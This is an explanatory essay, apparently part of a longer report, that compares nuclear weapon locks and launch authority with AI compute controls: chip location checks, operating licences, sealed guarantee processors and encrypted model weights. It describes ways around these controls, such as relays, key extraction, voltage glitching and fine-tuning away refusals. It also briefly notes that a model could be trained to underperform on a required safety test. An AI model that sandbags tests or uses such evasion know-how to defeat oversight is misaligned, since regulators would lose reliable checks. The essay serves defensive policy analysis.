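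American submarine crews could also physically launch without an outside code until the Navy installed the Trident Coded Control Device. Lewis and Tertrais date its introduction to "around 1997", and Knight-Boyle writes that the Defense Department finished installing it in 1997. Her source is a Pentagon report from February 1995, which can only have given a planned date, so 1997 is likely but not quite confirmed. American missile submarines were using a base in Scotland by March 1961, so their crews went without this lock for about 36 years, roughly twice as long as the Minuteman crews.

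### What the clean record can show

Nobody has reported an unauthorised nuclear explosion from any of these weapons, which is reassuring but weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Minuteman crews went about 15 years without an outside code. If the chance of an unauthorised launch had been 18% every year, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of no such launch in that time. British submarines have patrolled with nuclear missiles since 1968, and a risk of about 5% a year would give the same odds over those 58 years. The true risks were surely far lower, but the evidence for that is the keys, the votes and the screening, because the absence of a disaster cannot by itself rule out even risks this high.

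There are also reports of smaller failures. Blair quotes a 1962 Minuteman manual on an alarm that meant about half the conditions for launch had already occurred, so one more error or malfunction could start a countdown. Recalibrating the missile would prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair writes, the crew could only park a truck on the silo lid and hope it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened. He says crews parked trucks on silo lids several times during the Cold War for various reasons, including false signs of a launch. The fear in these cases was of a malfunction, so a code meant to restrain the crew might not have helped.

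Blair also cites nearly 1,500 incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, from a list released under the Freedom of Information Act. They range from broken handling equipment to deliberate violations of safety rules. Because the incidents are so different, their total is little help in estimating the odds of a launch, but the list shows that people sometimes knowingly broke rules written for their country's most dangerous weapons.

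### The president

The code that Minuteman crews have needed since 1977 restrains the crews but not the president, who has sole authority to order the use of American nuclear weapons and need not consult anyone. Knight-Boyle traces this power to August 1945, when President Truman took control of any further atomic bombing after the attack on Nagasaki. In 1948 Truman told his defence secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. The bombs had no locks then, so he restrained the military by keeping the decision, and as far as possible the weapons, in civilian hands.

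The president carries a card, nicknamed the "biscuit", whose code proves his identity to a military command centre. The centre, not the president, has the codes that unlock the weapons, and it sends them to the forces in an encrypted order of about 150 characters. It could do this within a minute, and land-based missiles could fire as little as two minutes after the order arrived. Crews cannot launch without the centre's codes, but only law and procedure can make the centre's staff refuse the president.

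General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received such an order when there was no crisis would ask questions and call in senior advisers. They would also have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order. The underground launch crews could not judge whether the order was lawful, because they would know almost nothing about why it had been given. Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Staff, worried more about a president who became erratic during a war, when a strike would be easier to justify legally.

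Senior officials have twice improvised a further check. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to bring any nuclear order to him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger for approval. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers to call him if President Trump gave a nuclear order. Knight-Boyle points out that subordinates were not obliged to follow either instruction, and that Schlesinger and Milley might have been unable to stop an order even if someone had told them about it.

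A technical check on a national leader is possible. Lewis and Tertrais report Blair's account of the Soviet system before 1991, in which the president and the defence minister each had to send a separate code, which the chief of the General Staff combined with his own. With a lock like this, the death or refusal of one key holder can block a legitimate order, and an unelected official may gain a veto over an elected leader. American presidents have resisted much weaker limits. Truman refused to give Britain a written promise to consult it before using atomic weapons. Eisenhower later agreed to consult, but the agreement made this depend on "circumstances at the time".

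## AI chips that limit where and how they run

A permissive action link works because it sits inside the weapon. The closest equivalent for AI would sit inside the specialised chips, usually called graphics processing units (GPUs), that train and run frontier models. American companies, led by NVIDIA, design most of the advanced ones. Engineers could add location checks fairly soon, but they still need years to develop operating licences, which would stop a chip once it had used up an allowance, and guarantee processors, which would supervise everything a chip does.

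### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, chiefly to keep them out of China. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) point out in *5G CATS* that these controls govern sales and do not verify where the chips end up. In August 2025, federal prosecutors charged two people in California with shipping NVIDIA GPUs to China through Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. On 1 October 2026, the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over the alleged diversion of servers worth more than $300 million. Investigators built both cases from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips had left.

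Nobody has a reliable total for smuggled AI chips. NVIDIA chips worth an estimated $1 billion reportedly reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. Senator Mike Rounds's office, quoted in Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, mentioned at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each.

Inspectors can visit data centres, but a 2026 indictment alleges that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro deceived them. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the defendants allegedly sent the real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the right labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Labels are easy to copy, so it would help if the chip itself could prove its identity and location.

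### Timing a chip's reply

GPS is poorly suited to verifying a chip's location. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that attackers can fake the signals, which also often fail to penetrate the walls of a data centre. The main alternative is to time an exchange of messages. A "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a private key stored inside the chip and returns it. The server then checks the signature, which proves that the reply came from something holding that chip's key, and measures how long the reply took. The number is new each time, so an attacker can't reuse a recording of an earlier reply.

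No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be. *Quantum position verification* gives the limit as *tc*/2, where *t* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 1 millisecond must be within 150 km. Light travels at about two-thirds of that speed in optical fibre, which lowers the limit to about 100 km. The 150 km limit is safer to rely on, because an attacker might use a microwave link instead.

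A chip's reply time gives only an upper limit on its distance from the server. If a chip in the same building takes 10 milliseconds to answer, the server can conclude only that it is somewhere within 1,500 km. Using several reference machines at known locations narrows the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance from each one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested this approach on a cloud machine against eleven false data-centre locations around the world. The timings ruled out nine of them and were consistent with the true site. The method also depends on having the correct locations for the reference machines. One of the 169 used in that test replied impossibly fast for its listed location, because the listing was wrong.

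The precision a regulator needs depends on the distance between the places it must tell apart. Singapore is well over 1,500 km from China, so even a fairly loose location check would detect a chip moved from one to the other. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a few milliseconds of timing uncertainty would make the check useless there.

Avellar and Grunewald rate these timing checks as highly effective and think exporters or regulators could introduce them in about a year. They add that the checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The cost seems modest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen landmark servers.

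### Relays, stolen keys and slow networks

Suppose a chip approved for Singapore is really in southern China, 2,000 km away. Its owner leaves a small computer in Singapore that forwards the landmark server's messages to the chip by fibre and passes back the signed replies. The signatures are genuine, so only the timing can expose the relay. Relaying adds about 1 millisecond to the round trip for every 100 km of fibre, or about 20 milliseconds in this case. If the server accepts only replies that arrive within 5 milliseconds, the relay fails, however good the equipment. If chips that really are in Singapore sometimes take 30 milliseconds to reply and the server has to allow for that, the relay may pass.

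Network delay therefore matters even though it cannot make a distant chip look close. Rajaraman and colleagues propose avoiding the ordinary internet by packaging a 5G radio with the GPU. In their simulations, honest replies over default 5G took between 27 and 57 milliseconds. A special low-latency service narrowed the gap between the fastest honest reply and the cut-off to 2.6 milliseconds, which is still enough to hide a relay over about 260 km of fibre. With that service, the check rejected every reply relayed from 300 km away, whereas with default 5G it did so only from 2,000 km. The simulations covered one device on an otherwise empty cell, and the scheme would need new chips and a private 5G cell at every approved site.

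Even with a perfect network, location checks fail if an attacker extracts the chip's private key, because any computer in Singapore can then sign the replies on time while the chip works elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard protecting this key as the main security problem for location checks. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest identifying each GPU by its hardware fingerprint instead. In small tests, they re-identified up to 100% of the chips, but it is hard to say from such tests how well this would work across hundreds of thousands of chips, or against somebody trying to imitate one.

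Honest customers also need protection from false alarms. Rajaraman and colleagues set their cut-off so that 99.9% of honest replies pass, but in a fleet of 100,000 chips, about 100 honest ones would still fail every round. An earlier design called PowerCATS would erase the key of any chip that failed, so the chip could not restart. Rajaraman and colleagues would only pause the chip until it passes a later check, and flag it for attention after nine late replies in 1,000.

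If late replies are independent, this rule would wrongly flag about one honest chip in a million over each 1,000 checks. If each chip is checked once a minute, a fleet of 100,000 would produce about one false alarm a week, which seems manageable. But a network fault can delay every chip in a building at once, so late replies, like the failures of missile crews, may not be independent.

### Operating licences

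A location check can only show that a chip may have moved. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, suggests that regulators could eventually lock such chips remotely. An operating licence removes the need for a shutdown command, because the chip stops working unless it receives a new licence.

Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks each control some circuitry that the chip needs. Every block has a usage allowance that falls as the chip works, and when it reaches zero, the block introduces faults that make the chip useless. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number, and the licensor signs a new licence containing that number. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into the chip. An old licence will not work because it contains the wrong number. Each block needs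 fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100.

Suppose a regulator wants a licence to cover 30 days of continuous work on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an H100. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the licence would allow about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. A chip that was busy half the time would take 60 days to use up that allowance.

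This is far below the amounts that concern regulators. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer would need about 3,900 of these chips working at full speed to reach that figure in 30 days. The licensor would therefore need to know which chips were working together, and one chip's counter would not reveal that.

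A RAND proposal that Ansari discusses would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed instead of stopping it. At that speed, using up the same 30-day budget would take more than eight years. RAND compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product in which customers pay to unlock features already built into a processor.

The length of the licence raises the always/never trade-off again. A smuggler who steals a chip with a one-year licence can use it for a year. With a one-hour licence, the smuggler gains almost nothing, but a legitimate data centre stops within about an hour of losing contact with the licensor. Rajaraman and colleagues accept this risk in their version, where cutting the radio link also halts the chip. An interruption to a chatbot may be tolerable, but NVIDIA's GPUs are also used in medical scanners and aircraft-tracking systems, so a regulator would have to choose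 carefully which chips to cover.

Licences have one security advantage over location checks. A chip needs only the licensor's public key to check a licence, and that key can't be used to forge new ones, whereas a chip that proves its location has to contain a secret key, which an attacker might extract. Bellovin's advice to keep the code out of a nuclear weapon follows the same principle. The licensor's signing key becomes extremely valuable, though, because anyone who stole it could license every chip.

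An attacker who has the chip can also attack the lock itself. Ansari lists disturbing the voltage at the moment the chip checks a licence, and editing its circuits with a beam of ions. He divides attackers into companies avoiding costs, well-funded groups, and states. He expects existing secure-start-up techniques to stop most companies, but thinks 40,000 transistors leave little room for the defences the block would also need against the voltage and power-measurement attacks available to well-funded groups. States could defeat individual chips in a laboratory, though doing so thousands of times would be economically implausible. He is more worried that a state might insert a flaw during design or manufacture that would affect an entire production run.

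### A guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure

A counter can enforce only the kind of limit its designers chose. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a programmable alternative called flexHEG. They would put the AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, general-purpose processor. This guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and everything outside. It could inspect all data and instructions passing in either direction, encrypt the chip's output, and sign statements about the chip's work.

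If somebody tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that wiped the secrets inside, including the signing key. The owner or regulator could also set the circuit to blow microscopic fuses, which would permanently disable the AI chip. The proposal keeps this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The fuses resemble the self-destruct mechanism that Wiesner wanted for nuclear weapons.

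The guarantee processor could verify claims that the chip's user wanted to prove, or it could enforce a set of rules. The proposal leaves open who would write the rules, with candidates ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Updates to the firmware, the basic software that runs the guarantee processor, would change the rules. The processor could require an update every three months, for example, and block the AI chip if none arrived. Governments could lengthen or shorten this interval as circumstances changed.

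The update requirement keeps security fixes current, but it also means that a chip's permission to run expires on a set date unless it is renewed. Whoever signs the updates can stop the chips by refusing to sign, or change what owners may do with hardware they have already paid for. If a group of states had to approve each update unanimously, any one of them could shut down everyone's chips, while under majority voting the minority would have to accept rules it had voted against. Petrie and colleagues want the designs to be open source so that every party can check them, which would help expose a hidden backdoor but would not settle who should vote on updates.

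Petrie and colleagues claim many uses for the system. Guarantee processors could exchange signed records across thousands of chips to prove that a model's training stayed below some number of operations, without revealing the exact number or how the developer trained it. They could refuse to run certain workloads without a licence, require safety tests during training, or make a large training run wait for several states to approve it. They could also release a model's encrypted weights only to approved hardware. The researchers' most speculative suggestion is to verify the behavioural limits programmed into military drones, though they admit that it would be very hard to stop an army from replacing the chip during a war.

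They are confident that some version is technically feasible, but expect early versions to have weaker security and simpler rules. A developer might also train a model to do badly on a required safety test, and no enclosure can prevent that. Ansari adds that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if that processor handled all its traffic.

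### Monitoring is closer than enforcement

Ansari compares these designs with the alternatives in a taxonomy of 20 mechanisms. Some mechanisms appear at two levels of readiness because a basic version is easier to build than a secure one.

| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, workload classification, power monitoring, trade data | Physical inspection | Closing cloud accounts, export controls, reporting rules for large training runs |
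| Near-term | Customer identity checks, software location checks, chip registries | Attestation with commercial hardware | Limits on networking between chips in a data centre, controls on chipmaking supplies |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip | Secure workload attestation, proof of training, flexHEG | Hardware off-switches, remote disabling, licences enforced by hardware |
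| Speculative | None | Approval of training runs by several parties | Networking limits built into chips |

The enforcement measures available now are nearly all administrative. Export controls are legal rules, and a cloud company can cut off only customers who use its own computers. Enforcement that would still work on a chip in a smuggler's data centre remains in the bottom half of the table. Ansari based the ratings on a literature review and did not build or attack any of the devices, so he could be wrong about individual entries. But it would be surprising if enforcement came before reporting, because errors that are tolerable in a counter that only reports would be unacceptable in one that could shut down a hospital's computer.

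Time estimates vary considerably. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location checks would take about a year, but they assume existing chips and software and aim to make smuggling more expensive, not impossible. Scher and Thiergart, who assume a government is trying to cheat, think on-chip location checks probably need better protection against tampering first. They would start with physical inspections, which need no new technology. They also thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

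Ansari cites an estimate that a way to count operations on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that enough of the new chips would come into use after another four years, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two years is shorter partly because retrofitting avoids the wait for old chips to wear out. Their estimate also leaves out installation, which would require reaching every chip, including those whose owners don't want to cooperate.

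Supporters of these controls could lose their chance if they delay. A government can require special hardware only while a few companies make the best chips, and Ansari warns that China's investment in its own chip industry may end that concentration before the strongest mechanisms are ready.

### NVIDIA, China and Congress

China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in 2025, soon after the United States lifted restrictions on the H20, a chip the company made for the Chinese market. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* reports that the regulator wanted to know whether anybody had backdoor access to the chips. It also demanded documents, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA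 denied this, and the public reports of the dispute contain no technical evidence for the claim.

NVIDIA went further in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, where it opposed adding such features in future. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It argued that any built-in control of this kind creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. Its main historical example was the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access that researchers found to have serious flaws.

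This is a strong argument against a secret shutdown command. It is weaker against a published licensing system, which customers could inspect before buying, though a stolen signing key would still be a disaster. It hardly applies to a location check that cannot turn the chip off. Buyers in China might reasonably object to all three, since a foreign government that can withhold a licence has power over them whether or not the mechanism is secret. Ansari thinks this political objection to remote disabling is harder to overcome than the engineering problems. He notes that even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, cannot shut one down remotely.

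In December 2025 NVIDIA announced monitoring software for data centres, describing it as optional and unable to change how a GPU operates. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* says this is about as accurate as locating a device by its internet address, which is well short of guaranteeing its location to within 150 km.

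NVIDIA changed its position on 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate about export controls. It would now require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* says the results will support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA also promised physical inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but that NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

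The requirement is still a procedural rule, because the operator installs the software and, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, can disable or remove it, though a chip that stopped reporting would look suspicious. The software also does not support much of the hardware that smugglers have allegedly moved. The Earthmade indictment named the A100, H100, RTX 4090 and RTX 5090. According to the list NVIDIA published when the software became generally available, the software supports only the H100 of these four, and offers signed attestation only for newer data-centre chips.

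Congress may soon require more. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had not endorsed the Act by then, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed agreed on 3 December, clearing the way for the final bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half-century.

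The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report suspected diversion, and the department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The choice between tracking and inventory monitoring could matter a lot, because tracking that required a timed, signed reply from each chip would have exposed the replicas in the Super Micro case, while an inventory that relied on labels might have counted them as genuine.

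Industry groups had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigned for the bill, replied that NVIDIA itself had called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already ran on H100s. NVIDIA's announcement has largely settled whether some tracking is possible, but not how well it would work against a determined smuggler.

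### Place and quantity are easier to measure than purpose

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes how some Chinese companies rent NVIDIA chips in overseas data centres instead of buying them. These chips would pass every location check. The Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access in mid-November 2026, but enforcing it depends on data centre operators knowing who their customers are. Avellar and Grunewald rate timing checks on location as highly effective, but they rate audits of the computing power that cloud companies provide as moderately effective and comparisons of a customer's declared use with its line of business as having low effectiveness.

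Software can sometimes infer what kind of work a chip is doing. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them against people trying to disguise their work. Even in a cooperative data centre, most alarms from such a classifier could be false. If 10 of 1,000 jobs are forbidden training runs and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it would catch nine or ten of the forbidden runs and wrongly flag about 50 permitted jobs, so only about one alarm in six would be genuine.

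Another approach makes some kinds of work impractical without having to identify them. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting, say, 128 chips closely to one another while allowing very little data in or out of the group. The text of questions and answers would fit through the narrow connection, but the much larger exchanges needed to train a model across many groups would not. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes fixed groups of chips in its plan for pausing large training runs, along with offline licences and caps on operations.

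Better training methods are weakening such limits. Developers have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier models. One project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its computers only once every 38 minutes.

Caps on the quantity of computing have a similar problem with small jobs. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training, so a cap aimed at new frontier models would still allow someone to fine-tune an existing one to remove its refusals. A regulator could lower the cap, but Ansari cites a warning that a cap low enough to stop attacks with small models would disrupt much ordinary academic and business work.

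Restricting a chip's use by purpose is even harder, because the chip may perform almost identical calculations for a permitted use and a forbidden one. A guarantee processor could do more than a counter, since it sits where the questions and answers pass and could block a model from running unless a content filter was also running. That would stop the hardware's owner from leaving the filter out, but it would not make the filter better at distinguishing permitted uses from forbidden ones.

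## Encrypted weights that run only on approved hardware

A lock on a chip affects every model that runs on it. A developer who wants to restrict a single model can instead encrypt its weights and release the key only to machines that prove they are approved. This needs no new hardware, because recent Intel and AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs already include the necessary protection. The developer can then control whether the model runs even when someone else holds the file, much as a permissive action link controls the use of a nuclear weapon held by someone else.

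### From encrypted file to running model

The developer encrypts the weights with a key, which is a long random number, and can then store the encrypted file almost anywhere. A thief could not feasibly guess the key, even with unlimited attempts. A standard 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, compared with a million for a six-digit weapon code, and trying a billion billion keys a second would take around 10⁵¹ years. Attackers therefore target the people and machines that handle the key.

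The chips still need the weights in readable form to compute an answer. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, explains that methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers are not yet practical for models of this size.

The weights are decrypted only inside a trusted execution environment. On a server, this is usually a confidential virtual machine, a self-contained software computer whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the server owner's operating system never has. The owner can start or stop the virtual machine but sees only encrypted data when reading its memory.

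The owner first starts a confidential virtual machine with software that the developer has approved. As the software loads, the processor calculates the software's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters even one character. The software then creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the protected memory, can decrypt it. The processor puts the fingerprint and the public key into an attestation report and signs it, and the GPU signs a separate report.

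A key server checks that both signatures trace back to the manufacturers and that the fingerprint is on its list of approved software. If so, it sends back the key to the weights, encrypted with the temporary public key. The protected software recovers the key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted connection. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design of this kind, in which the owner can run the service without being able to read the model, the questions or the answers.

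If the owner adds code to copy the weights, the fingerprint changes and the server does not send the key. Replaying an unmodified machine's report also fails, because only that machine has the private key needed to decrypt the server's reply.

The approved software might leak the weights, accidentally or deliberately. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to read its source code, and suggest that each party rebuild it from that code to check that it matches the version in use. Publishing the code reveals little because it contains no secrets.

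An attestation report mostly describes how a machine started. If an attacker later uses a bug to take over the software, the earlier report won't show it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of the evidence depends partly on trust in the hardware vendor.

Still, this arrangement differs substantially from an ordinary contract. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* calls attestation the point where "the business agreement becomes enforceable". A clause forbidding a customer to run the model on other machines is a procedural rule, and the key server turns that particular clause into a technical barrier.

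### Who holds the key

In NVIDIA's design, the developer holds the decryption key, so the design does not restrict the developer. NVIDIA says it does keep the weights from other parties, including the hardware's operator and the customer. A developer could, for example, install its best model in a bank's own data centre without giving the bank a usable copy.

Security also depends on where the developer keeps the key. The most convenient place is the key service of the cloud company that hosts the model. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could find the encrypted weights and edit the decryption policy to grant themselves access. The cloud company could technically decrypt the weights too. A key server on the developer's own premises avoids this but is difficult to build securely. The developer can also have a trusted execution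 environment generate the key and never release it, so no employee ever has it. RAND's recommendations effectively require this for models that need protection from states.

A customer might hold the key to a model it has fine-tuned on its own data. This would prevent the cloud company from reading the weights, but the customer could decrypt them, copy them and train away the model's refusals.

A government key holder would be closest to Kennedy's arrangement, with the company holding the machine and the state holding the code. The government could then prevent the developer from running the model without permission, provided that the developer had no other copy. Developers normally do have one, because training leaves readable weights on their computers. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the readable copy after encrypting it or training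 the model inside a trusted execution environment. An outsider would find it very hard to verify that no readable copy remained, since a terabyte of weights fits on one disk. The government would also be free to use the model as it liked.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a way for an auditor to run safety tests on a developer's model without either party showing its material to the other. The developer would send its encrypted model and the auditor its encrypted tests to the same trusted execution environment, which would run the tests and release only a signed overall result.

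### Splitting a key among several holders

A single key holder may be corrupt, or unreachable when the model has to restart. Splitting the key among five holders, so that any three can rebuild it, reduces both risks. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979, using the fact that three points determine a parabola but two do not.

Suppose the secret is 7. A dealer chooses two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and forms the curve *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*². The five holders receive its values at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The secret is *f*(0). If the holders numbered 1, 3 and 5 cooperate, they can calculate

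*f*(0) = (15/8 × 12) − (5/4 × 34) + (3/8 × 72) = 22.5 − 42.5 + 27 = 7.

The fractions depend only on which holders take part. Two holders learn nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret, some curve passes through it and their two points. Real systems make this exactly true by using remainders after division by a very large prime, and their secret is a full-length key instead of 7.

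The required number of holders sets the balance in the always/never trade-off. Suppose each holder independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of being unreachable.

| Holders who must act | Chance that corrupt holders can release the key | Chance that too few holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1 in 100 | 10% |
| Three of five | About 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Five of five | 1 in 10 billion | 41% |

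Requiring three of five key holders to agree makes both misuse and lockout less likely than relying on a single holder. Requiring all five makes misuse extremely unlikely but would often leave the model locked. As with missile crews, these estimates are valid only if the holders are independent. If three of the five work for the developer, the developer effectively holds the key.

Whoever combines the shares has the whole key, so the holders should send them to an attested machine rather than a person. The dealer who splits the key into shares also knows it, so ideally an attested machine should do that job too. Even then, the holders approve only the start of a particular program on a particular machine, not each question that somebody later asks it.

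### What is in use, and how much it slows a model

The GPU has to be inside the protected area along with the processor. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes an earlier system that combined a protected processor with an ordinary GPU, which exposed the weights to the GPU. NVIDIA's H100 and its newer Blackwell chips have a confidential mode that prevents this exposure.

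Companies have begun to sell services based on this technology. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI, which use Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights on business customers' premises, and Deepgram, which similarly protects the weights of its speech models. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* names Google, Microsoft's Azure and Tencent among the clouds that offer confidential virtual machines. The AI developer Cohere also has an encrypted service, though its *Security Model* emphasises hiding customers' questions and answers, including from Cohere. The four large providers in Ansari's survey had not introduced a similar service by May 2026.

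Early tests on the H100 found a modest slowdown. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured a slowdown below 7% for most typical queries, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found one of 4–8%.

A later test of two models on a rented Google machine was less favourable. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found that confidential mode produced about 15% and 17% less text than normal mode in the same time. The paper lists these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower, confidential speed. Users also waited 22% and 28% longer for an answer to begin.

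Much of the slowdown may come from software that developers have not adapted to confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same machine with confidential mode on and off. They measured a slowdown of 1–3% with careful configuration, but 30–40% with some standard software. The GPU's calculations took no longer, but each command from the processor took about 12 microseconds more because it had to travel through an encrypted channel. In a simple test program that sent about 181 commands for each step of text generation, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling the commands into one package reduced the slowdown to 4%.

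They work for Confidential.ai, so a replication by someone with less stake in the result would be useful. But their explanation is specific enough for others to check and would account for the wide range of published figures. Training had a higher overhead, about 10–13% on eight GPUs, because the GPUs have to encrypt the large amounts of data they exchange.

### Known weaknesses

Asad and Grunseid assumed the system was secure, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, one of its standard protections, switched off. There is therefore better evidence that the system adds little overhead than that it protects the weights well.

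NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes several threats, including physical attacks, bugs in the model-serving software, corrupt key administrators, and side channels, which are indirect clues such as the timing of operations. Excluding physical attacks is a serious limitation on a customer's premises, because the party the developer wants to restrain may have the machine for years. RAND's top two security levels call for protection against physical attacks. Engineers designed the later permissive action links to withstand capture, but NVIDIA does not promise that for its GPUs.

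Outside researchers have also found gaps. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security review of NVIDIA's confidential mode, calls it a major step forward but concludes that it protects most of the data and does not always protect the information surrounding it. NVIDIA keeps parts of the design secret, which makes the system harder to check. *CloakLM* (2026) argues that researchers have largely neglected the security of weights in GPU memory, and proposes splitting the weights up and shuffling their layout as extra protection.

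Bellovin advises keeping a nuclear weapon's unlock code out of the weapon. The same approach works well for a stored model file, but it cannot apply to a running model, whose readable weights are in the machine's memory. A commercial model is unlocked nearly all the time, whereas a nuclear weapon can stay locked for decades and needs its code only once.

The list of approved software also needs constant updating. If an old version with a known security flaw stays on the list, an attacker can run it, obtain the key legitimately and then exploit the flaw. An attacker can also steal the encrypted file now and wait for the key to leak or for better code-breaking methods. Changing the key afterwards protects new copies but not the stolen one.

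### RAND's five levels and the protections around the lock

Encryption during inference does not protect a forgotten backup or a training server. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, took a broader view and identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, according to Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote it. It also set five security levels, according to whom a system can probably keep out:

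| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met level 3. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first attempt at detailed requirements for level 5, the top level. In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, members of the RAND team called for a national effort to reach that level.

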